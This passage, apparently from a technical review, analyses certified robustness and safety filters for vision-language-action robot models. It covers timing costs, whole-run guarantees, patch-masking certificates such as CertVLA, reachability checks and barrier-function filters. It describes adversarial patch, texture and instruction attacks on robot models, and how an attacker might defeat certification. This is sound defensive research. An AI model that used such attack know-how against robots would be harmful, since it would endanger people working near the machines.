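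Early stopping saves time mainly on inputs that will fail. Seferis and colleagues could identify a prompt that would fail from a few samples, but certifying a prompt still takes the full number. The same is true of the method in *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to protect VLA models against printed patches by masking parts of the image and comparing the resulting actions. With an 8-by-8 set of masks, one of the settings they tested, a successful certificate takes at least 66 calls, or 6.6 seconds at the bench. If every candidate fails at its last check, the method makes 4,161 calls and takes about seven minutes.

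The published success rates for CertVLA don't reflect this computation time. Most of the tests use LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which Tai measured OpenVLA. Wen and colleagues point out that objects in such benchmarks stand still, so slow computation lengthens a task without directly changing its outcome.

A text filter is much easier to certify in the time available. It runs when the instruction arrives, before the arm moves, so the 200-millisecond deadline doesn't apply. Erase-and-check needs 21 checks to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens. At 100 milliseconds each, they would take 2.1 seconds, and a small classifier such as DistilBERT should need far less. A 30-second handover involves 150 policy queries but only one instruction. If a second model writes new instructions during the task, as one can for π0.7, each new instruction needs another 21 checks.

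### The slowest call

Most times in the first table are averages, but a deadline has to allow for the slowest call. The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on given hardware, for any permitted input and any starting condition. For simple control programs, engineers can often prove an upper limit on this time by analysing the code and the processor.

*Agentic Driving Coach* sets the deadline for each Llama 3 model at the longest time observed in 300 runs, and its program has a handler for calls that exceed the deadline. This is a reasonable way to choose a deadline, but the maximum of a sample isn't a proven limit. If later calls behave like the tested ones, the next call has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300, which is about one overrun a minute at five calls a second.

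A certificate makes overruns more likely because it uses more calls. The chance that at least one of 100 new calls is slower than all of the previous 300 is one in four. To show with 95% confidence that overruns happen less than once in an eight-hour shift, a developer would need about 430,000 test calls without an overrun. At 100 milliseconds each, that takes 12 hours. The result would hold only under the conditions of the test, such as its software, temperature and load.

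A time limit is difficult to prove for several reasons, some of which affect planners more than policies. A flow-matching policy does about the same amount of arithmetic on every call. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives the policy's call time as one pass through the vision-language backbone plus a fixed number of refinement steps, rounded up to whole control periods. With a period of 50 milliseconds, a call of 101 milliseconds therefore takes three periods. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the hardware, because GPUs and their drivers are generally built for high average speed, without a provable time limit.

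The response time of a planner that writes text also varies, because the length of its reply depends on the content. A reply of 200 tokens takes roughly ten times as long to generate as one of 20. The developer can cap the length, but a plan that breaks off halfway may be useless.

Shared and remote computers add waiting time to the model's own computing time. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenarios, several robots share a server that answers each of them at most five times a second. Over a public network, the wait may have no firm upper limit. A time limit bounds the wait, but the controller may then have to act without an answer, which Du and Chan compare to a lost packet in a networked controller. The controller can often keep using a supervisor's old settings for a while, but a policy's old chunk of actions runs out after a few actions, and another controller then has to take over.

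### The same input, a different answer

Some of the variation between calls on the same input is deliberate, and developers can switch it off. They can take the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random, or fix the starting noise of a flow-matching decoder.

Rounding can still change the result on the same hardware. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests they process together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs too. The answer to one robot's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

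This affects some certificates more than others. Testing all 200 permitted instructions on a fixed image proves nothing about later calls unless those calls repeat the same arithmetic. Lu and colleagues' argument requires the model to give the same action for identical masked images, so a flow-matching policy needs fixed starting noise. Randomized smoothing is less affected because its samples already include the model's randomness, and its bound holds as long as the deployed system draws from the same distribution. A developer who certifies in batches of 50 but deploys single calls should check that both give the same results.

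### Turning a safety region into a time budget

A late answer may be correct for a situation that no longer exists. Suppose the arm waits 2.8 seconds, the time Seferis and colleagues measured for a certificate based on 100 batched samples. The image is 2.9 seconds old when the first action starts, and a hand moving at one metre a second could be 2.9 metres from where the camera recorded it.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) proposes a way to decide how long a machine can safely wait. In its introductory example, a car's current command will remain provably safe for another 19 milliseconds, but computing and checking a new one takes 20. A scheduler that checks only whether the current command is safe now would start computing the next one too late.

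The method starts from a safety region, described by a function h of the machine's state. Suppose that the machine is safe whenever h is at least zero, and that h can't fall faster than a known rate α(h). The guaranteed time before h reaches zero is then

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from 0 to the current value of h.

If α is constant, this is distance divided by speed. Engineers derive the formula before deployment, so the running system only has to insert the measured state.

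The scheduler checks Φ at a fixed interval Δt. It requests a new command when Φ falls to L + 2Δt, where L is the longest expected time to compute, send, verify and install the command. When the command arrives, the scheduler calculates the command's time budget from the machine's current state and rejects the command if the budget is too short. If Φ falls to Δt, a fallback controller takes over.

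Malik's theorem assumes that L is a true upper limit, which nobody has proved for a large language model. But the fallback rule doesn't depend on L. If an answer is later than expected, the old command's budget runs out and the fallback controller takes over in time, so underestimating L causes an unnecessary stop rather than a collision. The proof does require the switch to be instantaneous and the fallback to be safe whichever state it starts in.

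The benchmark simulates a car that follows another. With Malik's limits on speed, braking and acceleration, h is the gap minus 5.55 metres, and the budget in seconds is

Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4) / 8.

A gap of 13.55 metres gives one second, and 8.55 metres gives half a second. Malik compared five schedulers, with computing times from 10 to 100 milliseconds. The two that used only the current gap violated the safety limit in every setting. One that updated on a fixed schedule stayed safe but made up to 625 updates, all unnecessary. Malik's scheduler and another that simulates the cars' motion at every check both kept h at 0.44 metres or more. On a small processor, one check took 2 microseconds with Malik's formula and 121 microseconds with the simulation.

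These results test the method less thoroughly than they might seem to, because in most settings Malik's scheduler never needed a new command, and it never used the fallback. The formula also ignores the cars' current speeds and assumes that they never approach each other faster than √(16 + 16h) metres a second, which is 12 when h is 8 metres. Malik states that the controller's design enforces this limit, but a car already at the limit would have to reduce its closing speed by 8 metres a second every second to stay within it, and it can brake at only 6. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, h falls from 8 metres to zero in 0.85 seconds even under full braking, although the formula allowed one second. The general theorem still holds, because it takes a correct rate α as given, but the benchmark's formula needs a stricter limit on closing speed.

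At the bench, computing time translates into distance in the same way. Suppose the hand moves at up to 1 metre a second and another safeguard limits the tool to 0.25 metres a second, so they approach each other at no more than 1.25 metres a second. With a check every 10 milliseconds, a plain policy call of 100 milliseconds requires a budget of 0.12 seconds, or 15 centimetres beyond the minimum safe distance. Adding 2.8 seconds for a certificate raises the extra distance to 3.65 metres, or to more than 12 metres if the 100 samples run one after another. A person and an arm can't share a workbench at such distances, so a system that required these certificates would spend most of its time in fallback.

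### Before deployment, per instruction or per query

Certificates computed before deployment don't have to meet the control loop's deadline. Certifying 1,000 test images with 100 samples each takes less than three hours at the arm's speed, though 100,000 samples each would take 116 days on one processor. These certificates help a developer compare models, but they don't cover new images the camera takes during deployment. Results that hold for a whole region of states, such as proofs about small controllers or a correct version of Malik's formula, carry over better to deployment.

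A certificate computed once per instruction can take a few seconds, which is enough time for erase-and-check. The certificate remains valid until the instruction's wording changes. Camera images change with every query, so such a certificate can't cover them.

Only a certificate computed for each policy query covers the current image, and at the bench it must be ready within 100 milliseconds. A slower certificate can run in the background, but it might not show that a decision was fragile until 2.8 seconds later, when the motion is already over. That result could still justify slowing the arm down from then on. A formula prepared in advance can run at every query, and even in the one-millisecond motor loop, provided that a sensor supplies the hand's position in time.

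## How can a guarantee for one decision cover a whole run?

Suppose the computer controlling the arm at the bench could finish a certificate for every policy query in time. A 30-second handover would produce 150 certificates, and an hour of work would produce 18,000. These don't simply combine into a guarantee for the whole run. Each statistical certificate has a small chance of being invalid, and these chances add up. A certificate may also permit a small change in the arm's motion, which changes the camera's view and what the model does next.

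### Thousands of small chances

At an error level of 0.001 per certificate, an average of up to 18 of the 18,000 certificates in an hour may be invalid. An invalid certificate doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, since the model's output may still be right or there may be no attack at that moment. But nobody can tell which certificates are invalid, so there is no useful guarantee for the whole hour.

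The usual remedy is the union bound: the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the chance of any invalid certificate in the hour below 0.001, each certificate needs an error level of 0.001/18,000, or 1 in 18 million. With randomized smoothing, this costs less than one might expect. If all n samples agree, the lowest plausible probability of the leading answer is α^(1/n), where α is the error level. The number of samples needed for a given radius therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/α:

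ln(18,000,000) / ln(1,000) ≈ 2.4.

Extending the guarantee from one decision to a one-hour run raises the number of samples needed for each certificate from 100 to 242. For a working year of 2,000 hours, each certificate takes about 350. If the computer stays at 100 samples per certificate, the certified radius for the one-hour guarantee shrinks from 1.5σ to about 1.0σ.

The union bound holds even if the failures are related, which matters because successive camera images are nearly identical. Each query still needs fresh noise. If the software reused the same noise all day, that noise would affect the arm's motion and therefore the later images, and the stated error level might no longer hold for them.

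Some certificates leave a chance of a bad outcome even when they are valid, and this second kind of risk takes many more samples to reduce. In the earlier mug example, 100,000 unanimous samples showed that the path from one noisy copy of an altered image is clear with at least 99.7% probability. With the remaining 0.3% risk per query, the chance that at least one of 150 paths runs into the mug could be as high as 45%. Reducing that to 0.1% for the whole handover, against the same change to each image, would take about 160 million unanimous samples per query.

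### Deviations that change the next image

A robot's mistake can change its later inputs, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. *DS-VLA* (2026), which studies how VLA models recover from disturbances, notes that a wrong action can alter the later states of the robot, the objects and the sensors. A certificate that permits a small change in the action therefore permits the robot to reach a position, and see an image, that never occurs in the undisturbed run.

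The software can compute a new certificate for the new image. That certificate limits how much the robot's action can differ from the one the model would have chosen in the same position without an attack. It doesn't limit how far the robot already is from where it should have been, so the robot can drift off course during a run even if every certificate is valid.

A simple model shows how much depends on the machine. Let e be the distance between the actual and the undisturbed motion at one query, and e′ the distance at the next. If each certificate permits a further deviation b, and the policy and the machine together multiply an existing deviation by at most a, then

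e′ ≤ a·e + b.

If b is one millimetre and a is 0.9, the arm corrects a tenth of its deviation each time, and the total deviation never exceeds one centimetre. If a is 1, the total can reach 15 centimetres after 150 queries. If a is 1.05, the formula gives a limit of 30 metres after the same number of queries, which is too large to constrain a robot arm.

Engineers design ordinary feedback controllers to keep *a* below one, and for simple machines they can prove that it stays there. VLA models come with no such proof, and they may not keep *a* below one. Li and colleagues explain that most VLA models learn by imitating expert demonstrations, so a deviation can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested mainstream VLA models with 17 disturbances to actions,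 instructions, environments and observations, and found the models most fragile when the disturbance affected their actions. In April 2026, Li and colleagues still listed certified robustness for whole trajectories as an open problem.

### Lessons from small agents and games

Researchers in reinforcement learning had tackled the same problem several years earlier. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points in a video game. Their agents were small networks, and many of the tasks were games like Pong or textbook control problems like balancing a pole on a moving cart.

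CARRL, an early method, uses bound propagation to pass a range of possible observations through the network and compute a lower limit on the value of each action (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). At each decision, the agent takes the action with the highest limit. These values are the network's own predictions of future reward, so the limit applies to the prediction, not to the reward the agent actually collects.

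*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends guarantees for single decisions to whole runs. It smooths the network's value predictions to give each action a certified radius. If an attacker changes every observation by less than the smallest radius in the run, every action stays the same. In a deterministic environment, the run then unfolds exactly as it would have without the attack. However, a single decision with a small radius limits the guarantee for the whole run, and in Pong the radius rose and fell periodically during the game.

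For larger attacks, CROP works out which other actions an attacker could cause at each step. It simulates every resulting branch to the end of the run, and the lowest total reward among them is a guaranteed minimum. The number of branches can grow very quickly, since three possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion. Wu and colleagues limit the search by pruning branches and reusing results, but in Pong they still obtained non-zero guarantees only for small attacks. The method also requires surroundings that always respond to an action in the same way, so it can't be used when those surroundings include a person at a bench.

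*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), does not require individual actions to stay the same. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation and plays complete games, and the researchers record how often the result is good. If this happens with probability p when there is no attack, then under attack it happens with probability at least

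Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where σ is the noise level, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier, and B is the attacker's budget for the whole run. The budget is the Euclidean length of all the changes taken together, and the attacker can spread it over the observations in any way.

The proof must cover an attacker who watches the run and adapts. The attacker's later changes then depend on earlier noise, so the usual argument for smoothing fails. Kumar and colleagues show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, and that no adaptive attack can do more damage than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. This reduces the run to the case of one altered input, so the same formula applies. They also construct an example in which an attack reaches the bound, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the agent or its surroundings.

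This theorem has several advantages for robots. The "good result" can be any yes-or-no property of the run, such as "the tool never touched the person". The theorem treats the agent and its surroundings as a black box, so people can behave unpredictably as long as their behavior follows the same statistical distribution in testing and in use. Engineers collect the samples before deployment, so each query in operation needs only one model call on one noisy image, which avoids the deadline problem.

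The guarantee covers only very small attacks. Suppose the arm completes 688 noisy handovers in a row, over 5.7 hours, without touching the person. This shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99%. The chance of avoiding contact is then guaranteed to stay above one half as long as the attack budget B is below 2.3σ, which is about 0.58 when σ is 0.25. Spread evenly over the 150 images of a handover, this budget allows each colour value to change by about a sixtieth of a brightness step.

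A 50% chance of avoiding contact is also far too low. To guarantee a 99.9% chance of avoiding contact under an attack with a budget of σ, the arm would have to complete about 320,000 noisy handovers without contact, which would take 111 days of continuous operation.

Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each bound. In pole balancing and in one-round Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the guaranteed average was higher than the average undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, they report that the certificates "do not scale with the length of the game".

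A related bound in CROP shows how the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. If the attacker can change each of H observations by ε, the total change can be as large as ε√H. The bound guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least a lower percentile of the reward in noisy runs without an attack. With ε at a tenth of σ, this is the 11th percentile for a run of 150 steps. For 18,000 steps, the percentile is so low that fewer than one noisy run in 10⁴⁰ would fall below it, so no practical number of tests could estimate it.

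Later work extended these guarantees to more kinds of attack and reduced the performance lost to smoothing. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) certify total reward directly, for several measures of attack size, and include attacks on the actions themselves. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward than ordinary ones even without an attack, and were hardly more robust under attack. They trained agents to cope with the noise and, for continuous actions, used the median of the outputs, which outliers barely affect. They also designed an attack that takes the noise into account. It cut the reward of their own game-playing agents by 61.8% on average, compared with 23.6% for a standard attack. Tests with the standard attack had therefore overstated the robustness of smoothed agents.

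*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the certified reward of smoothed agents still falls rapidly to zero as the permitted attack grows, because errors accumulate from step to step. Training agents specifically for a larger certified radius gave up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods in tasks where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a handover earns 1 point and a collision costs 10. A robot that injures someone in one handover out of 100 still averages 0.89. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a different quantity,

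(1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward, E is the average over runs, and a negative β gives extra weight to bad runs. With β = −1, the same robot scores about −5.4. They also found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified minimums, up to a point where excessive caution lowered them again.

These results show that guarantees for whole runs are possible, but the models were tiny by current standards. The largest observations in Kumar and colleagues' tests were 84-by-84-pixel greyscale frames, or 7,056 numbers each, whereas a single camera image in π0.7 has 602,112.

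### Certifying a run against a printed patch

CertVLA (Lu et al., August 2026) certifies complete runs of full-size VLA models under a narrow threat model. The attacker can put anything into one region of the image, up to a maximum size, for example by placing a printed patch in the scene. The patch may move between queries, and the attacker may adapt it to what the robot does.

The defence relies on a set of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. Any permitted patch, wherever it is, has to fit completely under at least one mask. If the masks are M pixels wide and start s pixels apart, this works for patches up to

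P = M − s + 1

pixels wide. A patch can start at most s − 1 pixels after the nearest mask to its left begins, which leaves M − (s − 1) pixels of that mask to cover it. The same holds vertically. For example, an 8-by-8 set of 75-pixel masks placed 22 pixels apart covers an image 224 pixels wide and any patch up to 54 pixels wide.

The software doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one. It picks a candidate mask i and computes an action chunk Aᵢ from the image with that mask applied. It then adds a second mask j and computes another chunk, Aᵢⱼ, and repeats this for every j. The candidate passes if

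d(Aᵢ, Aᵢⱼ) / Qᵢⱼ ≤ τ for every j,

where d measures the disagreement between two chunks, Qᵢⱼ is the normal disagreement for that pair of masks on clean images, and τ is a threshold. If the candidate fails, the software tries the next one. When a candidate passes, the robot executes Aᵢ.

One of the second masks must cover the patch, because the set covers every permitted position. The chunk computed with that mask is unaffected by the patch, and the executed chunk matches it to within the threshold. The argument works without knowing which mask covers the patch. It also works if the candidate mask leaves the patch visible, since the test then shows that the patch made little difference.

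This guarantee extends to a whole run, or rollout. If every query passes, every executed chunk agrees with a prediction that the patch did not influence. The guarantee involves no sampling error, so it holds with the same confidence after 18,000 queries as after one, which solves the statistical half of the problem for this threat model.

### Setting the threshold for whole runs

If the threshold is too strict, even clean runs fail the test, because hiding part of an image nearly always changes the action a little. Lu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to find a value that a new example from the same source will satisfy with a chosen probability.

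Each calibration example is a complete clean run. At each query, the method finds the candidate mask with the smallest maximum disagreement. The run's score is the highest of these values across all its queries, which is the lowest threshold at which the whole run would pass. With 19 calibration runs, a new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 50% chance that its score is no higher than the tenth-lowest calibration score.

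Each run has only one score, so there is no need to add up errors over its queries. Calibrating on single queries would work badly. If 95% of clean queries passed, independently of one another, only about one clean run in 2,200 would pass all 150.

Lu and colleagues chose a level of 0.5 for their main results, so the test may reject up to half of all clean runs. The level concerns only how often clean runs pass. A looser threshold would certify more runs, but each certificate would allow a larger deviation from the patch-free prediction.

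The size of that deviation also depends on the model. The test divides each disagreement by the model's normal disagreement for the same masks, so a model that behaves erratically when part of the image is hidden is allowed larger absolute deviations. The arm may therefore stray further in a certified run of one model than in a certified run of another, and the distance in centimetres can't be read from the threshold alone.

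### How often runs passed

Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models on four groups of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO. One attack used printed patches and the other altered the textures of objects. The table gives the average share of runs that succeeded with the defence, and the share that succeeded and passed the test at every query.

| Model | Patch: succeeded | Patch: succeeded and certified | Texture: succeeded | Texture: succeeded and certified |
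|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Results varied widely around these averages. In the tasks that test spatial relations, π0 succeeded in 82% of runs under patch attack, but 36% of runs were certified successes. In the longest tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 40% of runs under texture attack. Defending against a larger patch lowered both success and certification rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, the two models that Lu and colleagues examined more closely.

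π0.5 was tested on picking up and placing objects on a real robot arm, in ten trials per condition. It succeeded in 90% of trials without an attack, 40% with a printed patch, and 60% with the patch and the defence. Only 30% were certified successes. With so few trials, the true certified rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two extra successes are weak evidence that the defence helped. Still, the certificate covers complete runs of a modern VLA model on a physical machine, which none of the work on games attempted.

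In simulation, 56% to 94% of runs under attack both passed and succeeded, which is more than expected from the calibration. At a level of 0.5, the threshold should lie near the median score of clean runs, so about half of new clean runs should fail at some query. A small calibration set could have produced a loose threshold by chance, or many runs could have had identical scores. The test runs may also have been easier than the calibration runs, and then the 50% guarantee wouldn't strictly apply to them. None of these explanations would affect the argument that a certified action agrees with a patch-free one.

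CertVLA tests the images that the robot receives during a particular attack, so a different patch could make more queries fail and lower these rates. In image classification, researchers usually compute certified shares on clean images, and those shares are a minimum for every possible patch. When a query fails, the arm still executes an action, but without a guarantee. An attacker who can't mislead a certified run may therefore try to prevent certification instead.

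### What a certified run can still do

Like other stability certificates, one that covers a whole run does not correct the model's own mistakes. If the model would have hit the person's hand without an attack, a certified run can hit it too.

Masks can also make a robot ignore a person nearby. Suppose a person's hand fits under one mask, and the model slows the arm in response to the hand. A candidate mask that leaves the hand visible will fail, because the model no longer slows the arm when a second mask covers the hand. A candidate that hides the hand can pass, because the model can't react to the hand wherever the software places the second mask. The robot then executes a certified action that was computed as if the hand weren't there.

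The method cannot distinguish a hand from a printed patch, since both are small regions of the image that change what the robot does. The problem may not arise if the hand and forearm extend beyond the mask, if another camera still shows them, or if the threshold is loose enough to allow for the slower motion. But under this test, a certified action can depend only slightly on anything that fits under a single mask, which is desirable when the object is a sticker but dangerous when it is a hand. This requirement may also help explain the good results on LIBERO, where a model can often infer a hidden object's position from the rest of a familiar scene.

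The physical half of the accumulation problem also remains. Lu and colleagues' theorem compares each executed chunk with a patch-free prediction for the position the robot has actually reached, so small permitted deviations can still carry the robot away from the run it would have made without the patch. To conclude that the task succeeds, they add a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness, which requires the robot to succeed in every run where each executed chunk stays within the permitted deviation of a patch-free prediction.

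Under that condition, a certified run is certain to succeed. But the condition assumes that no sequence of permitted deviations can ruin the task, and that is the point in doubt. In the simple model above, the condition would hold if a were small enough and the task tolerated the remaining error, but nobody has proved that it holds for a VLA model. Lu and colleagues also test how well the models work with random masks. The results make the condition more plausible, but such tests can't cover every sequence. A certified run that failed would disprove the condition, but you can't tell from the published certified rates whether any did, because they count only successes. Even where the condition holds, it guarantees only that the robot completes its task, which it can do after knocking someone's hand aside.

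The limit on patch size is hard to enforce on a moving robot. The theorem requires the patch to fit under a mask at every query, but a sticker looks larger as a camera on the robot's wrist approaches it. A sticker that is 38 pixels wide from 60 centimetres away is about 76 pixels wide from 30 centimetres, slightly too wide for a 75-pixel mask. An engineer would have to limit both the size of any sticker on the bench and how close the camera may come to it.

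The test is also slow. With an 8-by-8 set of masks, each query takes at least 66 model calls: one for the unmasked image, one for the first candidate, and 64 for the second masks. The maximum is 4,161 calls. Storing results could roughly halve that to 2,081, because masks i and j hide the same parts of the image in either order. At 100 milliseconds per call, even the minimum adds up to 16.5 minutes of computation for a 30-second handover.

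## Can the machine be kept safe whatever the language model commands?

Engineers can leave the language model uncertified and place a small, verified component between it and the motors. The model proposes a command, and the component passes it on, changes it or replaces it. The safety proof then covers only the component and the machine's motion. It doesn't depend on how the model chose its command, so it still holds if the model makes errors, is slow or is under attack. Most of the difficulties come from the proof's many assumptions about where people and objects are and how they and the machine can move.

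### Switching while a stop is still possible

A fallback controller takes over when the model's command is late, unsafe or missing. For the arm at the bench, it could be a routine that brakes every joint and then holds the arm still. Engineers can verify such a routine thoroughly because it does so little. A monitor passes on the model's commands until one fails a check, then switches to the fallback.

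The check has to account for motion during braking. Suppose the arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre a second and can brake at 2 metres a second squared. It needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only when the tool reaches the edge of a protected zone around the person, the tool stops 25 centimetres inside the zone. If the person may also move towards the arm at 1 metre a second, the gap could shrink by another 50 centimetres in that half second.

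Before accepting a command, the monitor must therefore confirm that the fallback could still bring the machine to a safe state after the command is carried out, and keep it there. Standing still is usually safe for an empty gripper, but not for an arm pressing someone's hand against the bench.

Reachability analysis is one way to make this check. It computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach under a given plan, allowing for noise and for uncertainty about how the machine responds. If the set never touches an obstacle, the machine cannot hit one while following the plan. The calculation resembles bound propagation, but it passes the set through the machine's dynamics instead of the layers of a neural network.

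*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to small wheeled robots steered by GPT-4o. The model received the robot's position, laser range readings and distance to the goal as text. It returned a plan of three to five steps, each with a forward speed and a turning rate.

The researchers recorded 600 steps of noisy driving in an empty space instead of writing equations for the robot's motion. Their software fits a linear model to these data around each planned step. It then enlarges the predicted set to allow for the linear model's largest errors on the recorded data, for noise, and for whatever the robot might do between the recorded points. This last allowance depends on a Lipschitz constant, which here is the most the robot's response can change per unit change in its state or command.

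If the set for a plan touches an obstacle, the software nudges the commands in the direction that separates the two. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot returns to its previous safe plan. Every accepted plan ends with the robot stopped.

Safety follows by induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stay where it is. If it has a safe plan at one step, then at the next step it either receives a new plan that has passed the check or continues with the old one, which ends in a stop. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, and GPT-4o's replies affect only whether it makes progress.

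The theorem assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot detects them instantly. At the bench, returning to an old plan could be dangerous because the person's hand may have entered the planned path since the software checked it. The bounds also depend on a Lipschitz constant that Hafez and colleagues estimate from the recordings, assuming that these contain enough data for a valid upper limit. But the robot may be capable of a steeper response than any in a finite recording, and the computed set could then be too small.

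Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in simulation. On a laptop processor, the analysis took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. GPT-4o could deliver at most about 1.5 plans a second under its usage limits, so the analysis was not the bottleneck. However, four numbers describe the state of these robots, far fewer than an arm with seven joints and a moving person would need.

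### Slowing down near a person

A switch discards the model's command altogether. A safety filter built on a control barrier function (CBF) changes it as little as possible.

The function h is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. For the arm, h can be the distance from the tool to the person minus a margin. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

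where α is a positive rate constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. If h fell as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve h(0)·exp(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. Any permitted motion keeps h on or above that curve, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose the tool is 1.2 metres from the person, the margin is 0.2 metres, α is 1 per second, and the model commands 2 metres a second straight towards the person. Then h is 1 metre. If the person stands still, h falls at exactly the tool's speed v, so the condition becomes

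v ≤ α·h = 1 metre a second.

The filter cuts the command from 2 metres a second to 1. When h has shrunk to half a metre, the limit is half a metre a second, and at the edge it is zero. If the model also commands some sideways motion, the filter leaves that part alone, because for the moment it doesn't bring the tool closer. In general, the filter picks the command u that minimises

‖u − u_model‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

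Each pairing of an obstacle with a point on the arm adds its own condition. Computers solve such problems in about a millisecond, so the filter can correct individual actions long after the model has sent the whole chunk.

The guarantee depends on the measured distance. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the person may be only 1.1 metres away. The filter then has to use h = 0.9, which lowers the limit to 0.9 metres a second. A filter that ignored the error could let the tool come within 0.1 metres of the person while reporting a margin of 0.2 metres.

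A moving person changes the result much more. If the person approaches at speed w, h falls at v + w, and the condition becomes v ≤ α·h − w. If w is 1 metre a second, the arm has to stand still at a distance of 1.2 metres. At 0.7 metres it has to retreat at half a metre a second. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the condition, and the proof no longer applies.

A larger α permits higher speeds but requires harder braking. An arm that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α²·h. When h is 1 metre, that is 1 metre per second squared for an α of 1 and 16 metres per second squared for an α of 4. The calculation above treats the commanded speed as the actual speed, but an arm moving at 2 metres per second when the filter cuts the command to 1 needs time to slow down. The guarantee holds only if the filter's equations include that time.

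### Does a bounded model error mean a bounded deviation?

A barrier limits where a machine can go. A stability proof limits how far it strays from its intended motion, which is useful when a language model supervises another controller. In the design template by Du and Chan, an error in the model's settings shifts the controller's command by a limited amount. Let e be the tool's distance from its intended path, k the rate at which the controller corrects deviations, and D the largest shift in the tool's velocity that the model's error can cause. Then

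de/dt ≤ −k·e + D, and so e(t) ≤ e(0)·exp(−kt) + D/k.

If k is 5 per second and D is 0.1 metres a second, any initial deviation dies away and the tool ends up within 2 centimetres of its path. This is the simplest form of input-to-state stability, in which a bounded error by the model yields a bounded deviation of the machine. In Du and Chan's version, the limit on the final deviation grows with the size of the model's errors and with the time between calls.

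The argument needs a value for D, and therefore a limit on the model's error. Du and Chan assume this limit rather than derive it. They call the lack of stability proofs for loops that contain a language model the field's central open problem.

An engineer can still limit the error by making the software accept handover points only within a zone 30 centimetres across. The model then can't be wrong by more than 30 centimetres, whatever it outputs. This bound is valid, but it comes from the zone and would be the same for a model that chose points at random.

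Testing can support a tighter limit on the error. If 3,000 test calls produce no error above 5 centimetres, a developer can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 call in 1,000. A supervisor that sends new settings every ten seconds could still make such an error about once every three hours. The result holds only for situations like those in the test, and measuring the error requires knowing the ideal setting in each of them.

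These bounds help only if the intended path is safe. A VLA model generates that path, so researchers have mostly tried to protect people and objects by filtering the model's commands.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

Hu and colleagues published an early filter of this kind, VLSA, in December 2025. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model names the object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds that object in the camera images, and VLSA uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. A CBF filter then keeps the robot's hand outside the ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. VLSA fits the ellipsoid only once, so it doesn't follow an object that moves later. It also doesn't guard the rest of the arm.

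In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow call to a vision-language model. They found that a single attention head inside the VLA model π0.5 usually concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every control step and treats the object it points to as the target and all other objects as obstacles. When the signal is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. An image-segmentation model tracks how the objects move. If the filter finds no safe command, the robot stops.

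*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends VLSA's approach from the hand to the wrist and forearm, which it covers with five ellipsoids. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. The software follows the hazard by tracking a few points on it from one camera image to the next. This tracking needs little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor, where the filter itself takes about 2 milliseconds per step.

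The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the entire arm and whatever it is holding. The software uses depth sensor data to divide the workspace into occupied and free cells. It then solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the steady temperature of a body heated from within and kept at zero on its surface. The solution is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space, so it can serve as h for a scene of any shape.

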